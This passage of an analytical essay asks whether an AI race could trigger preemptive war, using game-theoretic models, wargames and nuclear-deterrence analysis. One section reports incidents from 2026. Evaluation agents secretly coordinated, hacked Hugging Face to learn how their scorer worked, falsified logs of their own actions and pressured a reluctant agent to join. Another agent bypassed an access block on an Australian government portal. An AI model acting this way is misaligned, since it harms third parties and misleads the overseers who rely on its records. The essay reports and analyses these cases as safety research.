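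If nuclear retaliation raises the losses from war to 5, war is worth 5 − 5 = 0 to the declining state. Peace is also worth less than before, because the state can no longer credibly threaten to fight later, so the rival can leave it with nothing after the breakthrough. But the declining state waits, because it can still have the first period's prize, which is worth more than 0.

In the next case, the cost is 0.1 again, but the breakthrough happens only with probability q, and both sides find out at the end of the first period. If it fails, the declining state still has a 50% chance of winning and can count on 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 from the later periods, or 5.4 in all. Waiting is therefore worth 5.4 − 3.6q on average. War is worth 4.9, so the declining state attacks if the chance of a breakthrough is more than about 14%.

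Even that figure depends on a very generous rival. If the two states split the first period's prize equally, waiting is worth 4.9 − 3.6q, and any chance of a breakthrough makes war the better choice.

The same calculation for other costs gives these results:

| Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of waiting if there is no breakthrough | Value of waiting if there is a breakthrough | Attack if the chance of a breakthrough exceeds |
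|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Never |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Never |

Increasing the state's losses from war twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2, raises the threshold by only six points. But once those losses reach 4, the state doesn't attack even if the breakthrough is certain. Two advisers who agree about every AI forecast could therefore give opposite advice if one expects the rival to absorb a cyberattack and the other expects nuclear retaliation.

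If a state believes that superintelligence will make nuclear weapons useless, it sees more benefit in attacking its rival first. The attack is no less dangerous, though, because the rival has nuclear weapons today. Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or provide a perfect defence against its missiles. If he is right, the declining state has less to fear from its rival's breakthrough, but just as much to fear from a war.

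Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, observes that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack for that reason alone. In the example, q is the leaders' estimate of the chance, which may be badly wrong.

The example also suggests that openness about AI progress makes war less likely if governments are already frightened enough to attack, and more likely if they aren't. When war would do little damage and the chance of a breakthrough is 20%, a government that doesn't know whether the breakthrough is coming always attacks. If it could find out in advance, it would attack only in the 20% of cases where the breakthrough was coming. But if the chance is 10%, a government that doesn't know will wait, and one that finds out will attack 10% of the time.

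#### If the lead is temporary

In this example, a short-lived breakthrough gives the declining state just as much reason to attack now as a lasting one, because the rival would attack while it is ahead. Suppose the declining state will catch up after one period, so that its chance of winning returns to 50%. The rival is then about to lose its advantage. If war costs the rival 0.1 too, fighting while it is ahead is worth 9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 8.0 to it. Waiting is worth at most 5.1, because the declining state will soon be able to demand 3.9 of the remaining prize.

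When the losses from war are small, a brief lead can be as dangerous as a permanent one. The United States did not fight to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, so real governments don't always behave like the ones in the example.

#### If the strike might fail

Instead of fighting for the whole prize, the declining state might try to destroy only the AI project. Suppose the breakthrough is otherwise certain, the two states split the first period's prize, and sabotage lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.1. If s is the chance that sabotage ends the project for good, sabotage is worth 1.2 + 3.6s, which is better than the 1.8 from waiting if s is more than about 17%. If retaliation raises that loss to 2, s has to be above 69%.

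A strike that only delayed the breakthrough by one period would gain roughly 0.4, and the government would soon face the same choice again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make the related criticism that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. The objection is especially serious for AI because the researchers and copies of their work may survive the bombing of a data centre.

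Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies, and each changes a different number in the example. Hiding or hardening an AI project reduces the attacker's chance of success. A threat of retaliation increases the losses the attacker can expect, though it works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Sharing technology or allowing inspections makes waiting more attractive to the other state.

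#### If everyone might lose control

Suppose that, in the example where war costs 5, the breakthrough also has a 10% chance of leading to loss of control, which would harm each state by L. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.1L to the declining state. War only halves the danger, because the declining state has an even chance of losing, and if it loses, the rival builds the system anyway. War is therefore worth −0.05L, which is better than waiting when L is greater than 20, or twice the value of the whole prize over ten periods. A government that thinks extinction is far worse than defeat might choose even a nuclear war.

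But the rival would suffer the same harm. Over the last nine periods, building the AI is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1L to the rival, compared with 4.5 if it abandons the project and the two states share equally. It would rather abandon the project if L is greater than 36. So war is a danger when L is between 20 and 36, because the rival wants to go ahead and the declining state is willing to fight to stop it.

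Disagreement about the risk makes this much worse. If the rival's engineers put the chance of losing control at 1% instead of 10%, the rival will go ahead unless L is greater than 441. This is another reason for governments to share what they know about loss of control.

### When striking first is an advantage

Fearon explains preemptive attacks by comparing two hostile states to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Living side by side for many years doesn't help, because whoever is shot first can't punish the shooter.

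In the $100 example, the combined cost of war is 40% of the prize. If striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, say from 30% to 75%, no peaceful split is stable. Under any split, at least one state would do better by launching a surprise attack.

Powell shows that this is another version of the commitment problem. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its power declines as soon as it decides not to attack. Suppose both superpowers had put their whole AI programme in one data centre, and either could destroy the other's with a single strike. Even if neither was about to make a breakthrough, each would have reason to worry every day it waited. Spreading the computers over many sites would reduce the pressure to strike first.

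Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for mistakes. European leaders apparently thought the advantage was very large in July 1914, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until the crisis began. This may be less reassuring with AI, because a new weapon could appear in the middle of a crisis, before anyone had experience of living with it.

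None of these models can predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also accepts that real wars can result from irrational leaders, or from leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the harm.

### Models of the race itself

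An influential model of AI races, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, may help explain why a state would start an AI project that might provoke an attack. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Skipping precautions makes a team faster, but it also makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. Teams take more risks if they strongly dislike a competitor winning. More surprisingly, they may also take more risks if they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

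Miles Brundage, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, says that AI companies are already cutting corners in this way. But the 2016 model assumes the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the model doesn't account for the players' incentives to invest.

In their own model, two countries choose at the same time between developing AGI carefully and accelerating. Exactly one will build it. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is smaller but still positive. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

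A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is more than c, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, the situation resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. An agreement to be careful could last, but each country still accelerates if it expects the other to.

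Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%, so that accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. One country's average payoff is then:

| Choices | If c is 10 | If c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It is careful and the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, a country gains 6 by breaking an agreement to be careful. When c is 25, it loses 9.

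The result depends on some questionable assumptions, including that the loser of the race still benefits from AGI. If losing means foreign domination, the loser's payoff, B, should be negative. Changing B from 20 to −100 raises the gain from accelerating to 40, so an agreement would hold only if the shared harm exceeded 40. Fear of a rival's superintelligence therefore makes a race harder to stop, even before anyone considers an attack.

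Another assumption is that one country's acceleration does all the damage. Once a rival has accelerated, being careful prevents no further damage, so a country may as well join in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might be greater if both accelerated. If B stays at 20 and each country that accelerates adds a cost of 20 for everyone, a country gets 56 from accelerating alone, less than the 60 it gets when both are careful. If its rival accelerates, it gets 24 by staying careful and only 20 by joining in. Both countries then prefer to be careful whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Much of the argument for racing therefore depends on whether a second reckless project would add to the danger of the first.

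Abraham and colleagues also study a race that continues over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until then, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress, and if one cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. Cooperation is easier when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime and when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

Suppose c is 10 and each country chooses one policy for the whole race. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from careful development has to be only 0.67 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the payoff has to be 6 higher. The model holds this chance constant, but if it rose as AGI got closer, an agreement that worked in the early years could fail near the end, when a rival would also have the strongest reason to attack.

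*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other but cannot attack. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in the basic one-round game both choose sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would prevent a race, whereas in Root's game the two countries carry it out.

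Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. Repeated play can help countries cooperate, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but Fearon's gunslinger example suggests why it might not help here. The threat of future punishment won't deter a country that expects to destroy its rival's ability to carry it out.

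The last version of Root's model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they assume a large shared danger. In both models, cooperation depends heavily on the assumed size of the shared danger, and nobody knows how large it is.

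### Acting out a crisis

Strategy games use human players instead of equations, and players can misunderstand each other, lose their tempers or invent an option the designers never considered. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" AGI simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants play senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They must recommend a response to a massive cyberattack while the government struggles to work out who was responsible. The second turn is set about a week later. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots. It again presents a national security crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a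 simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

These exercises are well suited to studying how American officials might argue about a crisis. They are less suited to testing whether China would attack an American AI project, because the participants play the American side and China's moves have to come from the scenario or the people running it.

*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session of another game, Intelligence Rising, in which 12 players (former government officials, academics and AI researchers) competed in teams. The game had reached 2026, and each team was racing to build AGI. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

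The moderator told the players about the connection between export controls and war, so the session is not evidence that one leads to the other. A different moderator could have announced that the ban had increased smuggling, or had slowed China's AI programme so much that its leaders lost interest in racing. The real evidence from the session is the American team's early choice of a complete ban, but one session can't show how common that choice would be.

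The designers also decide whether sabotage works and whether the victim can tell who did it. In the worked example, changing the numbers for assumptions like these was enough to change the decision from attacking to waiting. Players who risk nuclear war in a game don't face its real consequences, so they may be bolder than real leaders would be.

Repeating a scenario with new participants, as RAND did, helps separate the effect of the scenario from that of the players' personalities. But four runs are too few to estimate how often governments would attack. Even if half of all groups would choose to strike, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four did. Hundreds of runs would solve that problem, but they wouldn't correct a mistaken assumption about retaliation that every run shared. The designers could test how much an assumption matters, such as the chance that the victim traces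 the sabotage, by running the same crisis with similar groups and changing only that assumption.

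## Evidence from AI systems: could one state's uncontrolled AI endanger others?

The claim that a rival's loss of control would endanger every state holds only if people can lose control of an advanced AI, the harm can reach other countries, and the harm can be bad enough to destroy a state. The behavior of AI systems in 2026 provided good evidence that control can fail and some evidence that the effects can cross borders. There is no comparable evidence that such a failure could destroy a state, so that claim still depends on forecasts about much more capable systems.

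### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure involved AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve hidden text from a program to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from each other.

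According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on such tasks left notes for one another in a shared internal service, and the notes grew into a message board.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched did not take part.

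Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. The following week, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

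OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise what this meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its own agents were responsible.

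### Was this a loss of control?

OpenAI kept some control over its agents. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and locked away the model most responsible. But this ability to intervene didn't protect Hugging Face while OpenAI was unaware of the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alarm.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Training each agent to behave well may therefore not be enough. If each of the 1,200 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about six in a million. The message board also let one agent pass a discovery to hundreds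 of others.

The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the records it examined, though all were small tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, since people would rely on similar records to find out what an AI had been doing.

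The incident was arguably an avoidable mistake. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, attempts to break into the surrounding systems became more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains a similar claim about its other safeguards.

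These are OpenAI's estimates, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work. OpenAI also tuned its monitoring after the event to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the comparison may make the monitoring look more effective than it is. If a hundredfold improvement cut failures from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that does a million runs a day would still have 100 failures a day.

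METR's account has limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But METR and OpenAI agree about the main events, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Together, their accounts are strong evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own AI for days.

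### Failures that cross borders

An incident in Australia is better evidence of danger to other countries than the attack on Hugging Face, which offers little because the company is American. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it was denied some information on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent found a way round the block. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

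OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But nobody had given this agent a hacking task, whereas in the Hugging Face incident a company had asked its AI to break into systems and it broke into the wrong ones.

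OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five Australian government websites. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

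Weaker evidence comes from DseWiki, a little-used German-language website about programming. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to continue on a backup page. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggests a link to the company, though anyone can choose such a name.

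So an AI can do unauthorised things in a country whose government has no say over it, which isn't surprising because the internet crosses borders. But no AI in these cases kept running abroad after its owner had tried to switch it off. The models were still on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut them down.

Even a failure this limited could be dangerous at a tense moment. Suppose China found an American AI agent inside a military supply database during a crisis over Taiwan. Washington might truthfully say that a company's agent had got in by accident while looking something up, but Beijing would have no good way to check. If the company took 12 weeks to work out what had happened, Washington might not know the explanation in time to give it.

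Brundage describes a faster version in his paper for Kreps and colleagues. In a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automated systems on each side react to the other's moves and cause serious harm before any human understands what is happening. The AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent, or even very clever. A government worried about this has good reason to want quick notification of accidents and a working hotline, but much less reason to bomb a data centre, since that would start the war it was trying to avoid.

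### Could a failure destroy a state?

None of the 2026 incidents came close to threatening a state. To threaten a state, an escaped AI would probably have to keep itself running against its owner's wishes, get hold of computers and money, and cause damage that governments could neither stop nor repair. The agents at Hugging Face broke into other people's computers, but they were pursuing a test score, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

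Brundage calls this kind of reassurance an "inability argument", meaning that an AI is considered safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. He doesn't expect such arguments to hold for long. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, we can infer little from the modest damage in Australia about what a similar failure would do a few years later.

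A more optimistic view is that failures will become more expensive but remain local and recoverable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects a future full of "normal AI accidents". The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to catch an error. Jackson cites scenarios for AI accidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe.

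If this is the usual outcome, the argument that rivals must stop a superintelligence project is much weaker. Jackson points out that a country slower to develop AI but better at managing accidents could eventually overtake the leader. A rival that expects the leader to keep hurting itself can wait, and would be foolish to start a war instead.

But Jackson thinks small accidents could grow, just as an untended campfire can burn down a forest. In his worse scenarios, the accidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and a country's survival could depend on its ability to recover.

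AI failures might spread partly because many organisations could be using the same model. Suppose ten countries run their power grids with ten unrelated AI systems, each with a 1% chance of a disastrous failure in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten instead use the same system, and the failure comes from a flaw that appears everywhere at once, the chance is 1%. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, but ten failures at once would be much harder to recover from than ten at different times.

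Even then, the ten states would suffer a terrible blackout but survive, because people could go back to running the grids themselves. A failure would be unrecoverable only if the AI could defeat the people trying to recover from it. So the claim about survival depends mostly on whether AI can become vastly more capable than it is now.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or help factories make more of them, and each success could also attract more investment. A foreign government could watch a chip factory by satellite during the years it takes to build, but a software improvement might spread through a data centre in an afternoon without any sign visible from space.

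AI agents already do much of the engineering in AI development, but progress hasn't necessarily sped up to match. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and humans did the other 20% at their old speed, development would go at most five times faster. At 95%, the limit would be 20 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work without explosive progress, then speed up sharply when it automated the last few steps. A foreign intelligence service that counted only the share of work done by AI could badly overestimate or underestimate the laboratory's progress.

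The Hugging Face incident provides unplanned evidence about this. The agents divided up a days-long research project, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others, and METR found that they reached some milestones they couldn't have reached alone. AI research without humans would need this kind of organisation. But the project was aimed at a check that OpenAI had never installed, and if a laboratory let its agents choose their own research, they might spend a fortune on a similar mistake.

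David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume a rate of growth they haven't justified. An important reason to doubt this rate is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Doubling the density of a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, where one slow step holds up everything else.

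As in Bostrom's equations, the outcome depends on how quickly improvement gets harder. Suppose an AI finds an improvement worth 10 points on some scale of ability, and this helps it find another. If each improvement is 80% as large as the one before, the total gain levels off near 50 points. If each is 20% larger, the gains keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of electricity, limits them.

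The usual reply is that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. Chip companies took decades to find and train 18 times as many researchers, whereas a laboratory with enough computers can copy its best AI researcher 18 times in a day. This reply is good but incomplete, because the copies need computers to run on and more for their experiments. New ideas might get harder to find faster than the supply of chips grows. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger, and Thorstad seems right that the burden of proof is on those who are confident of an intelligence explosion.

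Still, his argument is mainly about speed. AI could instead become dangerous to states after 30 years of ordinary progress, which would give governments longer to prepare and let them learn from smaller failures along the way. They might not learn much, though, if the people who see the early signs don't report them. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first signs and the attack on Hugging Face, and it didn't use that time well.

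### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers on topics including the speed of technological progress and the risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

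Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

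The second median should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The participants were probably guessing, and the wording affected their guesses. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey is fairly strong evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the right number is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

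These numbers also cover every AI that anyone might ever build, so they overstate the risk from one rival's project. Suppose the total risk is 5% and one Chinese project accounts for a fifth of it. The United States would remove at most one percentage point of risk by destroying that project, and less if another laboratory took over the work. An attack with a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war would be a very bad way to achieve this, unless the attacker thought extinction was far more than ten times worse than the war.

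### How competition weakens safeguards

Given enough time, developers might fix many of these problems before an AI became powerful enough to threaten a state, but Brundage thinks competition will stop them from taking that time. He notes that developers train AI on more data than anyone could read, don't understand much of what happens inside it, and sometimes reward it for seeming to finish a task when it hasn't. Checking for these problems takes time, and a company that stops to check may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

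Some evidence for this view predates the 2026 incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy saying that it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Researchers at RAND found that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out hackers working for a capable state. Such a state might run a stolen model with fewer precautions than the company that built it.

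Shorter testing might mean that companies have got better at it. Brundage replies that they would then be catching more problems before release. As evidence that they aren't, he notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and that people reported Anthropic's coding system was cheating on programming problems. These examples support his argument but don't prove it, because a company could catch more problems than before and still miss some, particularly if its models were also becoming more complicated.

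The Hugging Face incident fits his argument only loosely. OpenAI says it left safeguards off to measure what its models could do, and does not mention pressure from competitors. Afterwards it paused some training and held back its largest planned training run, which it said set back its research significantly. A company that cared only about winning would not have done this. But OpenAI slowed down after the accident, and if an AI were powerful enough to threaten a state, there might be no chance to do so.

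Competition between governments could have the same effect, as the 2016 model of AI races suggests. Brundage expects states to find delay intolerable once they believe their rivals are being less careful. If so, the risk that China loses control of its AI depends partly on how hard the United States competes with it, and American officials who fear a Chinese accident could make one less likely by giving China less reason to hurry. Brundage thinks the two countries could agree on human oversight, since neither gains if the other loses control of its AI.

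## Military and technical analysis: could a controlled superintelligence defeat other great powers?

A state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate another nuclear power only if it no longer had to fear retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, assumes that the first state to build AGI will dominate the second in every field and that the loser will be unable to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of Hendrycks and colleagues, makes the weaker claim that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence.

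Several specialists in nuclear strategy are sceptical because they think a nuclear power with a few years to respond could keep enough of its weapons safe. Their arguments are weaker against a breakthrough that takes months and that no other country notices.

### How sure would an attacker need to be?

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could escape retaliation. It could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

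A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps show how reliable the attack would have to be. Let π be the chance that a first strike works, V the value of success and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. Ignoring the cost of preparation, the strike is worth making only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D. Leaders who judge D to be 100 times as large as V should attack only if they are about 99% sure of success. They would also have to reach that confidence without a realistic test, because they could not rehearse the strike against the enemy's actual submarines.

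Missiles in silos are the easiest to find because they don't move, but their owner can launch them on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the best technical case that AI could overcome such obstacles. He notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low flight path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which would leave the defender very little time to decide whether to launch. Submarines and mobile launchers are a harder problem for the attacker.

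### Finding submarines

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide. AI might help create one by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites, and instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field. Pimpale proposes a large group of radar satellites that would detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites that could detect even stationary ones down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

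Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Pimpale acknowledges that the satellites' lasers need clear weather and that their radar detects wakes. A submarine sitting still under cloud could therefore escape both. The drones would then have to find it, but most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

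A defender can make its submarines harder to find without having equally good AI. Winter-Levy suggests jamming the sensors, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of any foreign navy.

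Still, submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. It could never track them well enough for a splendid first strike. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 40%, and it could be carrying as many as 200 warheads. Even at 99% per submarine, there is a 10% chance that at least one survives.

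Building the sensors would take years, and rivals would see much of the work. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine. China has also driven its launchers through Beijing in parades, so an AI could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available.

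An attacker can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing its exact location by bombarding the whole area it might have reached. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km an hour and one warhead can destroy it anywhere within 80 square kilometres. If the attacker's information is 30 minutes old, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 35 warheads. If the information is five minutes old, one warhead is enough. With hundreds of launchers to hit, newer information could make an otherwise impossible attack feasible.

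The defender benefits from the same geometry, since a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Lalwani, drawing on work by Thomas MacDonald, mentions other cheap countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting and building decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, though the other side might well take that as the start of a war.

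This route should worry sceptics more than the submarine one, because it may need little new hardware. If the satellites are already in orbit, better software could improve the search within months. Winter-Levy points out that other states might not know about the improvement, and so wouldn't know they needed more decoys.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence system would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and destroy them, all in less than 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might be able to stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

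Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike and are launched at cities, and the defence has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, five would get through. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one city would almost certainly be hit.

Firing more interceptors at each warhead seems to solve the problem:

| Interceptors per warhead | Average number of warheads that get through | Chance that none get through |
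|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% |

But these figures assume that each interceptor fails independently. If a decoy fools the first one, it will probably fool the second and third as well. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a trick that defeats the whole system. On average, five warheads still get through, but now there is a 95% chance that none do and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The defender could not be sure before the war whether its interceptors would fail independently or all together.

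An attacker can also add cheap decoys. If each of the 100 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, a defender firing three interceptors at every object needs 3,000 interceptors. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data about them, and the attacker could hide its decoys or test misleading ones.

Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon thinks a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory, perhaps by bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes. Ukraine did something similar with conventional weapons when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

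Pimpale replies that a shield and a first strike would work together, so neither has to be perfect. If only 20 warheads survive the strike and the shield has a 95% chance of stopping each one, one gets through on average, and there is a 36% chance that none do. Whether those odds would tempt a government depends partly on how it views losing cities. Many academics think losing even a few would make victory meaningless. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that holds the second view has more reason to want these weapons, and its rivals have more reason to fear them.

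### Could AI make the weapons cheap enough?

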